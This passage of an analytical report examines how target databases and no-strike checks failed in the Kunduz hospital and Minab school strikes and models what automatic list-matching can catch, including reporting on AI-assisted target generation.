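| 2:08 | The crew open fire | Campbell |
| 2:19 | MSF in Kabul calls the NATO mission | MSF |
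| About 2:20 | Special operations staff ask for the target's coordinates | Margulies |
| About 2:22 | US staff ask the crew about the hospital, and the crew say it is untouched | Margulies |
| 2:32 | MSF in New York calls the Pentagon | MSF |
| 2:33 | An officer tells the operations room that the aircraft is hitting the hospital | Cox |
| 2:37 | The crew fire the last round | Cox |
| 2:38 | The operations room calls for a ceasefire | Cox |

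The exchange at about 2:20 was another chance to compare coordinates. Staff knew by then that something was hitting the hospital, and they asked where the gunship was firing. If they had got the target's position and compared it with the hospital's, they could have called off the attack about 15 minutes earlier.

Instead, someone asked the crew whether they had hit the hospital. The crew did not have the no-strike list and did not know where the hospital was. They replied that they had damaged only the T-shaped building and structures beside it. The T-shaped building was the hospital, but the answer sounded reassuring to people who thought that building was the intelligence headquarters.

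Even after the officer's announcement at 2:33, nobody acted at once. Cox quotes a statement, probably by the task force's chief of operations, who wrote, "My initial reaction was to do nothing about the strike." He did not know what was happening on the ground, and he gave the commander there the benefit of the doubt in a case of self-defence. Such deference is sensible when troops are in danger, but here it delayed the ceasefire until the firing was over.

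Official accounts differ on what ended the attack. Central Command says the special forces commander on the ground realised the mistake and halted the strike at about 2:38. Campbell says the aircraft had already stopped firing when headquarters and the commander realised the mistake at 2:37. Cox's times, which come from the investigation report, support Campbell's account and suggest that the attack ended because the crew had finished, not because anyone ordered them to stop.

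The length of the delay also depends on when the count starts. Human Rights Watch says the attack continued for eight minutes after commanders learned that the aircraft was shooting at a hospital; by Cox's times, it continued for four. Central Command called the steps several people took after MSF's calls "inadequate."

MSF's log conflicts with the American time for the end of the attack. MSF staff in Kabul texted the NATO mission at 2:56 to insist that the strikes stop, and told a UN liaison officer at 3:13 that they had stopped. An earlier MSF statement, which UNAMA and OHCHR cite, said the attack lasted 30 minutes after the first warning, which would put its end at around 2:50.

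The investigators used video from the aircraft and transcripts of its radio traffic to calculate that the attack lasted 30 minutes and 8 seconds. Such recordings are better evidence of when the guns fired than messages relayed from Kabul and New York, but the military made and kept them, and its conduct is in question. Cox, who accepts much of the official chronology, says he has no adequate explanation for the difference.

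Information also travelled slowly. According to the log, MSF's contact at the NATO mission replied at 2:52 that he still did not know what had happened. This was well after the time the Americans gave for the end of the strike.

### What the command changed

U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) lists the measures Campbell ordered. More than 9,000 personnel had received extra training on the rules of engagement by the end of November 2015. Campbell also ordered a review of the targeting process and told units to apply the no-strike list, including Central Command's database. Staff loaded the list onto aircraft before take-off and verified the coordinates of MSF's sites and similar facilities in Afghanistan.

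The command gave MSF's leaders a direct contact for its command centre. This could shorten the chain of calls that took so long on 3 October, if the person who answers can quickly find out which aircraft are firing and where.

Defence secretary Ashton Carter ordered commanders to take further steps within four months, according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. The Military.com news report *All Commands to Teach Lessons Learned from Kunduz Airstrike Tragedy* (2016) says units had to study the Kunduz strike before deploying, especially what to do when technology fails.

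The public list of reforms does not include a unified system for vetting targets, although Campbell had named its absence as a failure. He said only that the command had made corrections "as appropriate." The list also does not include a rule that crews and ground controllers must read the target's coordinates back to each other before firing. Campbell's revised targeting procedures may contain either measure, but they are classified. The published reforms make it more likely that people will have the no-strike list, but do not specify who must compare it with a target.

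### Discipline without criminal charges

The military disciplined 16 service members, including a general. Campbell dealt with 12 who were in Afghanistan. He removed or suspended some from command and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining. Five had to leave the country. Votel, who then led US Special Operations Command, considered the cases of five who had returned to the United States, including an officer whom Campbell had already removed. He issued four letters of reprimand or admonishment and sent three aircrew members to boards that would review their flight certification. The Army's special operations command handled the fifth case, reprimanding the soldier and requiring recertification.

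None of the 16 faced criminal charges. Central Command said it did not call the attack a war crime because the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts."

Several lawyers rejected this reasoning because a person can also commit a war crime recklessly, by knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Just Security cites rulings by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that a person who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully." American military law also punishes some reckless killings. Human Rights Watch points to an officer the army court-martialled in 2013 after his reckless orders led to the deaths of two Afghan civilians.

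The International Criminal Court's statute is narrower on this point because its crime of attacking civilians requires intent. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) proposes a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians, to distinguish it morally from attacking them on purpose. According to the article, the evidence of recklessness in Kunduz is sufficient.

Margulies agrees that Central Command was wrong about intent but doubts that prosecutors could have convicted anyone of a war crime. US forces as a whole had the information they needed, but it was spread among many people, and perhaps no individual knew enough of the risk. With so many errors in sequence, it would also be hard to show that any one person's mistake caused the deaths. He thinks a charge of making false statements was more plausible against the ground force commander, a major who said he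 had seen an attack on the convoy. Investigators found that he could not have seen one from where he was.

Cox defends the decision not to prosecute and blames the military's training and terminology. He says the people involved sincerely believed they were following the rules, and he considers the investigators' legal findings unsound. He had discussed the case with friends who advised the commanders, so he is not a detached observer. But *"Mistakes" In War*, a law review article on civilian casualties in US counterterrorism operations, also emphasizes institutional causes, arguing that repeated errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from them.

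Central Command's stated reason is weak because it treats the lack of intent as decisive. A court would have had to consider what each person knew. Someone who recognised a substantial risk that the people below were civilians could have been reckless without suspecting that the building was a hospital. The crew's doubts and the sensor operator's view of the real target suggest that some of them had reason to see that risk. But the crew asked for clarification several times, which does not look like indifference. Just Security notes that courts have not settled whether recklessness requires such indifference, so the outcome of a trial would have been hard to predict.

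### MSF's questions and the call for an outside inquiry

On the day the Pentagon released the investigation, MSF published ten questions. It asked how the Afghan description had matched its hospital, whether anyone on the ground could see the intended target, and why nobody called off the attack sooner. It also asked who was ultimately responsible for 42 deaths and whether the United States considered its forces negligent. Cox offered his own answers in 2020 because the military still had not published any after more than four years.

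MSF had reason to want an outside investigator. The first American statements, collected by the Afghanistan Analysts Network, said the strike was aimed at people threatening US forces and might have caused "collateral damage" to a nearby medical facility. Two days later Campbell corrected this, saying Afghan forces had reported coming under fire and asked for help. The investigation later found that nobody had fired from the hospital. When the Pentagon published the report, it blacked out the investigators' recommendations, so the public could not tell whether they had advised criminal proceedings.

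MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, set up under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol to examine violations of the laws of war. The commission needed the consent of both the United States and Afghanistan to begin. UNAMA and OHCHR also called for an independent investigation, and said the published information did not show that the military inquiries had been independent or effective enough. MSF was still calling for an independent inquiry in April 2016, after the Pentagon had released its report, according to JURIST's *US report*.

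## Corrections that never reach the target database

In Belgrade, the target database stayed wrong because nobody reported that the embassy had moved. In Minab, a city in southern Iran, unnamed officials say an analyst wrote in 2019 that a building in the target database had become a school. The record did not change. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile that was almost certainly American destroyed the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

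### The route of a correction

Correcting a stale record takes four steps:

1. Someone notices the change, perhaps an analyst comparing satellite images or an aid worker who passes the building every day.
2. That person reports it to the organisation responsible for the record.
3. The organisation changes the record in MIDB.
4. People planning strikes use the new record. If nobody has reviewed a record for years, they see a warning and check the site before attacking it.

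A correction can get lost at any of these steps. In Minab, according to the officials, the analyst's report went into a system that was not linked to MIDB, and commanders later passed over warnings that their intelligence was old.

An analyst who notices a mistake usually has to file a change request instead of correcting the record directly. This protects the database from careless edits, but every correction then depends on one office passing it to another. An analyst who enters a note in an official system may reasonably think nothing more is needed, much as MSF did when the Pentagon confirmed that it had the hospital's coordinates.

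### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls upstairs. The war had begun that morning, and staff were sending the children home. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Many parents said they were first told of the closure half an hour or less before the strike.

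These details come from Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. Counts of the dead differ:

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, as Reuters reported in July | More than 175 | Not given |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The last two figures are the most reliable. The prosecutor lowered an earlier official count of 168 after investigations that included DNA tests, and Iran had no obvious reason to understate the deaths. The prosecutor's total includes 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified all 157 people in its minimum count by name and found that every child among them was 13 or younger. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although news reports often call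 the building a girls' school.

The pattern of damage suggests that the school building was itself a target. The Newswav article *Old intelligence and AI* describes at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh directly on the school. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the building was on the American target list.

### What the United States has confirmed

Very little of the explanation is official. According to Airwars, the United States had said by June that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base, but had not admitted harming civilians. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Stewart and Ali (2026) report both statements in the Reuters article *Lawmakers demand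 Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

The claim that old intelligence caused the strike comes from unnamed officials and other people who know the investigation. In March, Associated Press (2026) attributed it to a US official and a second person who had heard the preliminary findings. Reuters and the New York Times published similar accounts that month. Two more specific claims have less support. Three sources told CNN about the bypassed warnings, and one source told Bloomberg that the analyst's note dated from 2019. Some of these people may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so the reports may have fewer separate sources than they appear to.

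Cooper ordered an investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April. On 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end." In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on.

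*TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a Yeshiva World news item from 23 September, says the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the investigation, so nobody outside the government can check the unnamed officials' account against the evidence.

The military had also not conducted a standard review of the strike. After an attack, analysts assess the damage in up to three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged. In the third, the DIA usually studies all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report from July, that the first two stages had indicated American responsibility within a week, but nobody had ordered the third.

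An unnamed US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Another of CNN's sources disagreed. The official also said the general's report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

The delay matters for other targets as well as for assigning blame. While the war continued, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews. CNN's sources said commanders still launching strikes could have used this information to avoid similar mistakes. If other records of targets in Iran had the same fault, the people using them may not have known what had gone wrong in Minab.

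### A record that may once have been right

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the naval base inside the same perimeter, and images from 2016 show a fence between them. According to the Washington Post's analysis, the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

The target data did not reflect these changes. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA's coding still marked the school as a military target. One of the Washington Post's sources said the list described it as a factory. Both could be true, since a base can contain a workshop or factory. Either way, a search of the database for schools would have missed the building, and it could have passed the no-strike check.

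Cooper's statement that the school was on a missile base would not explain the missing record, because the Joint Chiefs' 2015 rules require a school inside a base to have its own entry. Experts told the Washington Post that being beside the compound, or even inside it, did not make the school a legitimate target.

The error in Minab also differed from those in Belgrade and Kunduz, where someone mistook one building for another. Central Command's planners apparently had the location they wanted but were wrong about what the building was used for. Better geolocation would not have helped, and reading the coordinates back would only have confirmed the attack.

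The New York Times reported that targeting staff had relied on images that nobody had updated for seven years, far longer than the 90 days that the Joint Chiefs' 2015 rules normally allow for estimating harm to civilians. But the age of the images does not fully explain the mistake. Images from about 2019 would have been taken after the fence, separate entrances and play area were added, and an analyst reportedly recognised the school that same year. A newer photograph would have given staff another chance to recognise it, but they would still have had to question the database entry for the building.

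### The note in an unconnected system

The most detailed account of the analyst's note comes from Katrina Manson of Bloomberg. A Russian news site translated her June 2026 article as *Обо всем знали* (2026) ("They Knew Everything") and credited it to The Wall Street Journal. Her sources said the analyst was studying possible future targets in Iran and saw that a site listed as a naval facility had become a school. The analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence system, but that system was not connected to the official database the United States uses to develop targets, and the information never reached the commanders.

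The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one person that the building looked like a school. The analyst could have both told a colleague and made a written record. If so, neither step got the correction into the database.

CNN's sources gave a similar account. One said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings did not get into the database, according to The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

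Manson also reports that staff reviewed the site several times after 2019 without correcting its entry. Her sources do not explain why. The reviewers may have looked only at the old record, or seen the school and assumed that someone else had reported it. Either way, the missing link between the two systems was only part of the problem, because the repeated reviews should have given the analyst's successors a chance to make the same discovery.

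According to her sources, at least two databases in which analysts comment on images have never been linked to the official target database. Someone therefore has to copy each important comment over by hand. An analyst may write many comments in a day, most of them irrelevant to any target, so an important one could be missed.

Linked systems could show the analyst's comment to everyone who opened the target's record, and keep showing it until the responsible organisation had accepted or rejected it. The software would not have to change the record itself, so the rule about who may edit it would still hold. Linking the systems would also have shown the word "school" to the people preparing the strike, provided that the comment carried the right coordinates or identification number.

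The DIA did not directly address the faults when Bloomberg asked about them. A spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough work of the agency's analysts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes the Bloomberg report as the Los Angeles Times published it.

### Warnings that commanders passed over

Even without the analyst's note, the planners had a reason to recheck the target. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets displayed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence. The sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. Two of the sources said that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

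This accusation is more serious than the claim about the note, because commanders who bypassed a warning would have chosen to accept a risk, while staff could have missed a comment in a separate system without knowing it existed. The Pentagon has not confirmed the account. It referred The New Arab's questions to Central Command, which did not respond before publication.

The warnings would have been more useful to a commander if few targets had them. If most targets in Iran had the same warning, a commander could have inferred that the data was generally poor, but not that the school needed particular attention. CNN's sources describe intelligence about potential targets in Iran as severely out of date, which suggests that the warnings were common.

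Rechecking everything would also have taken a long time. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic AI model used in the military's Maven targeting software, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2016 rules, the agencies that vet targets normally take ten working days to review a batch of about twenty. One team reviewing 1,000 targets one batch at a time would need 500 working days, or about two years. Several teams could share the work, and urgent requests go faster, but commanders still could not have finished it on the eve of a war.

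They could instead have first attacked the targets for which they had recent intelligence and left the rest until someone had reviewed them, starting with old records of buildings near homes, schools and clinics. The hurry came from the timing of the campaign. The school's building could not move, and no published account suggests that it posed an immediate threat.

Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had formally vetted the target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but vetting is optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. If the agencies did vet the target, they too missed the school.

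Reporters also asked whether AI had caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed human error, citing its own unnamed sources, who said that analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. The faulty record was much older than the software. But a program that proposes targets faster than people can review them makes every outdated record more dangerous, even if the program makes no mistakes.

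### A database that people update by hand

MIDB's problems extend well beyond Iran. In Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, the official in charge of its replacement describes it as more than 30 years old and "manually intensive." People have to type in new information, and there are far more sites worldwide that might matter in a war than people available to review them.

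The DIA and other agencies therefore concentrate on the countries that seem most important. This is reasonable, but it means the oldest records cover places where the United States does not expect to fight. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years old in the mid-2010s. Some staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand.

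A similar effort began in 2017, when relations with North Korea worsened sharply. The agencies collected new satellite images and other intelligence to update several thousand old targets there. The most important updates took more than a year.

In 1999, Tenet warned against relying on such a rush. The North Korean case shows how long such a rush can take. The analysts had time to finish because war did not come. In Iran, the United States helped choose when the war began, but the war started before all the records were up to date.

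Bloomberg saw an unpublished targeting document that the Pentagon had revised in April 2026, two months after the strike. The document acknowledges that people develop targets at many levels and in many places at once, and that no single system connects them. It directs everyone involved to share intelligence in standard forms and not to depend on local databases. Staff can follow that instruction only if their tools can exchange data.

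### The planned replacement

The DIA began developing the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) in 2018 to succeed MIDB. The agency wants MARS to collect and combine much more information than MIDB can, and to automate some of the work that analysts now do by hand.

Two years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the project. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) concludes that the old system could not meet current needs, but most of its criticism concerns the management of the new one. The DIA had held workshops and public meetings for the commands and agencies that would use MARS, but it had no full plan for consulting them. Users disagreed about how well the agency was listening and did not know whether their comments affected which features it built.

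The GAO also described a technical problem relevant to the 2019 note. MARS has to take in intercepted signals, text, images and other data, and no single data model (the fixed plan that sets what each record in a database contains) can hold them all. MIDB's data model suits facts such as a name, a position and a category code. An analyst's remark that a building now looks like a school is harder to fit in, because it is an opinion about an image and may conflict with the existing code.

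The DIA was building MARS in small steps and adjusting it in response to users' comments. The GAO thought this would reduce some risks but would not address all those posed by new technology. Its one recommendation was that the DIA write a detailed plan for consulting users. The DIA did so in June 2021, and the GAO closed the recommendation. The closure shows only that the DIA had a plan, not that the finished system works.

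Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* reports that a spokesperson expected MARS to be fully operational in 2026, about a year later than planned. MARS was at first available only in certain places, which the DIA declined to name, but the agency was about to put it on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information, where far more people could use it. The programme's chief later told Defense Daily that MARS would be fully operational early in 2026 and that the DIA would then retire MIDB.

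The strike on Minab happened while MARS was supposed to be replacing MIDB. In June 2026, Bloomberg still described the replacement as a Pentagon plan. The DIA does not appear to have announced since then that MARS is fully operational, so MIDB was probably still in use when the war began and for at least some months afterwards.

Finishing MARS earlier might have saved the school, but only if the DIA had connected it to the system that held the analyst's note and brought in old notes as well as new ones. The software would also have had to match the note to the right building and alert someone with authority to change the record. If the agency had simply copied MIDB's entries into MARS, the new database would still have listed the school as a military site. And a commander in a hurry could have ignored an alert from MARS as easily as one from the existing software.

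### The people who keep the data current

Some of the staff who might have found the school worked on preventing civilian harm. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. It called for dedicated staff in the commands, a common system for data on civilian harm and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In December 2023, Instruction 3000.17 made much of the plan standing policy and assigned responsibilities for it.

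The centre opened in 2023 and at one stage had 40 civilian employees. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that it had trained 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere before the cuts. Allam (2026) writes in the ProPublica investigation *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the programme called for detailed mapping of where civilians were before an attack. According to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio, civilian harm teams also helped to build no-strike lists.

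The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, the acting head of the Pentagon's policy office and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision on them by April 2026.

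Commands and agencies cut back without waiting for one. They stopped paying for the data system, lost or reassigned many of the specialists, and lost staff and leaders at the centre. An official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with its own instruction, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that a plan to restore compliance was necessary.

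Allam reports deeper cuts than the inspector general's summary describes. About 90 percent of the programme's staff had gone, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although a handful of others later filled in. An unnamed official also told NPR that the team was down to one person, but a Central Command spokesman denied to the Associated Press that only one person was doing this work. The two sides may differ on whether to count officers who fill in part-time.

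The best evidence for a link between the cuts and Minab is a former official's statement to the Associated Press that work on updating the no-strike list had stopped. If that is right, the command lost people whose work might have included looking for schools near Iranian bases in the year before the war. The school could be found even in a list of Iranian businesses. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year, but they were speaking about American operations in general, and many of them worked in the programme.

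The timing of the mistake suggests that the cuts were not the main cause. The analyst wrote the note three years before the 2022 plan existed, and the record was still wrong when the programme was at its largest. Even then, the Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for many actions until December 2024. The data system was due to enter service in October 2025, but it was meant to track harm to civilians, so it might have held nothing about a school that no one had yet attacked.

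The shortage of targeting staff is older still. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's main AI project, told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of fighting insurgents. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, however few people it had.

The cuts therefore probably removed one of the last chances to find the school, but the conditions for the mistake had existed for years. The cuts may also have made it harder to establish the facts afterwards. In May, according to The Intercept (2026), Cooper said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on Iranian hospitals and schools. The data system that lost its funding in 2025 could have helped corroborate them. The former head of harm assessments at the centre called the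 inspector general's report a "whitewash" because he thought it played down how much of the programme had been lost.

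## What automatic matching against a list can and cannot catch

More staff and better databases would improve the records behind a no-strike check. Software could take over the comparison itself, which needs only four steps:

1. Take the coordinates of the point the weapon is meant to hit.
2. Draw a circle around it, wide enough to allow for errors and for the weapon's effects.
3. Search the no-strike list for any site whose outline touches the circle.
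4. If there is one, warn the operator or block the strike. If there is none, let the strike proceed.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain how to size such a circle in their rules on estimating damage. They use two kinds of error. Target location error is the radius around the recorded coordinates that contains the target's true position 90 percent of the time. Delivery error is the radius around the aim point within which 90 percent of the weapons land. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 8 and 6 metres combine to 10 metres. Analysts then allow for the distance at which the warhead can do harm. If that is 90 metres, the circle has a radius of about 100 metres. (These figures are invented, because the real tables are restricted.)

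This margin covers mistakes in measuring a building's position, but not choosing the wrong building, as the analyst did in Belgrade.

The third step works better with outlines than with single points. Suppose a hospital's grounds are 300 metres across and the list gives only their centre. An aim point just inside the gate would be almost 150 metres from the recorded point, so a search for listed sites within 100 metres would not find the hospital. The database should hold each site's outline, but the minimum table that the Joint Chiefs prescribe for a saved no-strike list has only one set of coordinates per site. A program that reads only this table could let through a strike on a correctly listed hospital.

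In the fourth step, the software can either warn the operator, who then decides, or block the strike until someone with authority lifts the block. A block would fit the existing rule that a command must normally take a site off the list before attacking it. The Joint Chiefs require the command to record the time and reason for each change to the list, and the software could hold the strike until both are entered. Because the rule has an exception for troops under fire, the block would need a quick override. People in a hurry might then use it for other strikes too.

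### Places with no record

If the search finds nothing, the strike goes ahead, as though a place with no record were safe to attack. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the database as false. It works for an airline, where a passenger with no booking has no seat, but it works badly for a no-strike list, which may omit real hospitals.

A safer program would classify each site as protected, confirmed military, or unknown. Someone would have to examine an unknown site before the strike could proceed.

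The rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff already require this kind of caution about the buildings around a target, but not about the target itself.

Treating buildings without a record as unknown would create a lot of work, because most buildings in a city probably have no entry in a military database. Staff could manage this for targets they plan over weeks. A gunship crew supporting troops at night would often get the result "unknown" and would need someone on the ground or at headquarters to identify the building quickly.

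The program would also need a strict definition of "confirmed military." The school in Minab apparently had a record, as part of a naval base, so a program that checked only for missing records would have allowed the strike. In Belgrade, an analyst had entered the supposed FDSP headquarters in the database based on the same mistaken identification. A record should count as confirmation only if someone has verified it recently, using evidence that did not come from the target proposal. Under that definition, the program would have classified both buildings as unknown.

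### Five conditions for stopping a wrong strike

Suppose someone has mistaken a protected site for a military target. A program that matches coordinates against a list will stop the strike only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The list includes the site (L).
2. The record gives the right position, to within the margin (R).
3. The computer that runs the check has a current copy of the list (C).
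4. The check uses the point at which the weapon is actually aimed (A).
5. The warning stops the strike (W).

The chance of stopping the strike is the product of five probabilities:

P(stop) = P(L) × P(R | L) × P(C | L, R) × P(A | L, R, C) × P(W | L, R, C, A)

The vertical bar means "given that," so the second factor is the chance that the position is right given that the site is on the list. The formula omits the comparison itself because a computer will almost never get it wrong.

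Nobody has published measurements of these probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. If each of the five is 0.95, their product is about 0.77, and matching misses nearly one wrong strike in four. Making one of the five perfect raises the product only to 0.81. For matching to stop 95 percent of wrong strikes, each condition would have to hold about 99 percent of the time.

Improving the weakest condition helps most. If one condition has a probability of 0.5 and the other four have 0.95, the program stops 41 percent of wrong strikes. Raising one of the four stronger conditions to 1 increases this to 43 percent, while raising the weak one to 0.95 increases it to 77 percent. The first two conditions depend on people who maintain the records, so staff cuts like those to the civilian harm teams could lower both without any change to the program.

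An average can also hide the strikes most at risk. If half of all wrong strikes arose in careful planning, where each condition holds 99 percent of the time, and half in a rush, where each holds 91 percent, the average for each condition would still be 95 percent. But the program would stop 95 percent of the wrong strikes in the first group and only 62 percent in the second.

### Running the program on the three strikes

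With a 100-metre margin and the data that existed at the time, the program would not have flagged the Belgrade strike. The target folder contained the embassy's actual coordinates, but the embassy's record still placed it at its old address, about four miles away. A margin wide enough to reach that address would have covered about 130 square kilometres and flagged nearly every target in the city.

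The result for Kunduz depends on which point the program tests. The table assumes the program has the current list, which was available at Bagram but not on the aircraft.

| Point tested | Distance from the hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates the ground controller gave the crew | About 400 metres | No match |
| The field where the sensors first pointed | Up to about 400 metres; accounts differ | Probably no match |
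| The building the crew were aiming at, measured from the normal orbit | 0 | Match |
| Coordinates the crew sent to Bagram | 0 | Match, one minute before firing |

The first row shows how an automated check could have given false reassurance. The controller's coordinates were correct for the intended target, so software that checked them when the request came in would have found no protected site within 100 metres. The crew would then have aimed at a different building.

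A program aboard the aircraft should therefore keep checking where the guns and sensors are pointing against the no-strike list. This check might have failed while the gunship was eight miles away and its sensors were inaccurate. Once the aircraft was back in its normal orbit, where Campbell says the coordinates lined up correctly, the program would have shown that the crew's target was inside the hospital.

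A warning that named the hospital would probably have stopped the crew, who had repeatedly asked for clarification. It would have been less likely to stop them if someone had told them that the Taliban controlled the hospital, as one special forces officer had wrongly reported that day.

In Minab, the program would have let the strike through if the school had no record of its own. A separate record with the school's outline would have produced a match.

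A warning about a neighbouring site might also have alerted planners to the error. According to The Washington Post, walls built in 2022 separated what is now a medical clinic from the buildings around it. If the clinic was on the no-strike list and close enough to the school, the program would have produced a warning about it. Someone investigating that warning might have noticed that this part of the old base was no longer military. But planners could also have responded by choosing an aim point that spared the clinic, leaving the school on the target list.

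Minab also shows how the fifth condition can fail, though the warnings there concerned old intelligence rather than a match with a protected site. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, summarises a CNN report that both MIDB and its planned replacement, MARS, carried warnings that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Staff were short of time and first updated the targets they considered high-level, such as mobile missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-level targets, including the school, still had old data when the war began.

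Giving priority to mobile targets, such as launchers, made sense for keeping locations current, because buildings do not move. But a building's use can change, and a system that ranks updates only by how quickly a target might move will leave the records of former military buildings until last.

### The cost of a wider margin

A wider margin would catch some errors in recorded positions and some cases where the crew aims away from the coordinates it was given. It would also produce many more warnings about strikes on legitimate targets.

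Suppose that protected sites lie at random, with an average of five per square kilometre. A circle with a radius of *r* kilometres has an area of πr² square kilometres, so it contains 5πr² sites on average. The chance that it contains none is e^(−5πr²), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of a warning is 1 − e^(−5πr²).

| Margin | Average number of listed sites inside | Points flagged | Warnings per 1,000 targets |
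|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 m | 0.04 | 4% | 39 |
| 100 m | 0.16 | 15% | 145 |
| 200 m | 0.63 | 47% | 467 |
| 300 m | 1.41 | 76% | 757 |
| 400 m | 2.51 | 92% | 919 |

The number of warnings rises quickly because doubling the radius quadruples the circle's area. Air Force Times reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, so the last column represents roughly that first day. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each warning, the reviews would take about 24 hours with a 100-metre margin and about 153 hours with a 400-metre margin.

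Real targets and protected sites are not scattered at random. An isolated missile base may have no school for miles, while an office in a city centre may have several protected sites within a short walk. The kinds of site on the list affect the number of flags even more. If staff include apartment blocks, shops and markets, there might be 50 sites per square kilometre, and even a 100-metre margin would flag 79 percent of points.

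Future wars could involve far more targets, perhaps thousands or even tens of thousands a day in a war with China, suggests David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* On the same assumptions, 10,000 targets would produce about 1,450 warnings a day with a 100-metre margin. Deptula thinks tools that check for civilians would not apply to many of those targets, such as an invasion fleet or a deeply buried command centre. But an unnamed Pentagon official quoted in the same article warns that a faster war puts civilians at much greater risk. Deptula's examples are persuasive, but only if planners have identified the target correctly, which they had not in Belgrade and Minab.

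Too many warnings can make the program less effective at stopping mistakes. Suppose that widening the margin from 100 to 400 metres raises the probability of the second condition from 0.95 to 0.99 and of the fourth from 0.95 to 0.98. If frequent false alarms then lead reviewers to act on only 60 percent of the warnings that matter, the overall chance of stopping a wrong strike falls from 0.77 to 0.53. The wider margin helps only if reviewers act on at least 88 percent of those warnings.

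Even a 400-metre margin might not have caught the Kunduz error from the controller's coordinates, since published accounts put the hospital and the intended building up to 440 metres apart. A 450-metre margin would have reached the hospital but, with five sites per square kilometre, would flag 96 percent of points. The warning would also have indicated only that a hospital was nearby. This could have helped a crew searching for a building by its shape only if they had marked the hospital's position before choosing a building.

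A better program would block a strike if the aim point falls inside a listed site's outline, and notify the analyst who estimates damage if a site is merely nearby. With five sites per square kilometre, each 50 metres square, only about one random point in 80 would fall inside an outline, so blocks would be rare enough to take seriously. All three strikes would have called for a block, because the weapons were aimed at the protected buildings themselves. Catching them required accurate records and the right test point, but not a wide margin.

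### What Hamre's "99.9 percent" measures

The figure that Hamre gave Congress reflects one known misplaced target among about 900. It measures how often staff located targets correctly. It is almost no evidence of how well the no-strike check catches location mistakes, because a correctly located target has no such mistake to catch.

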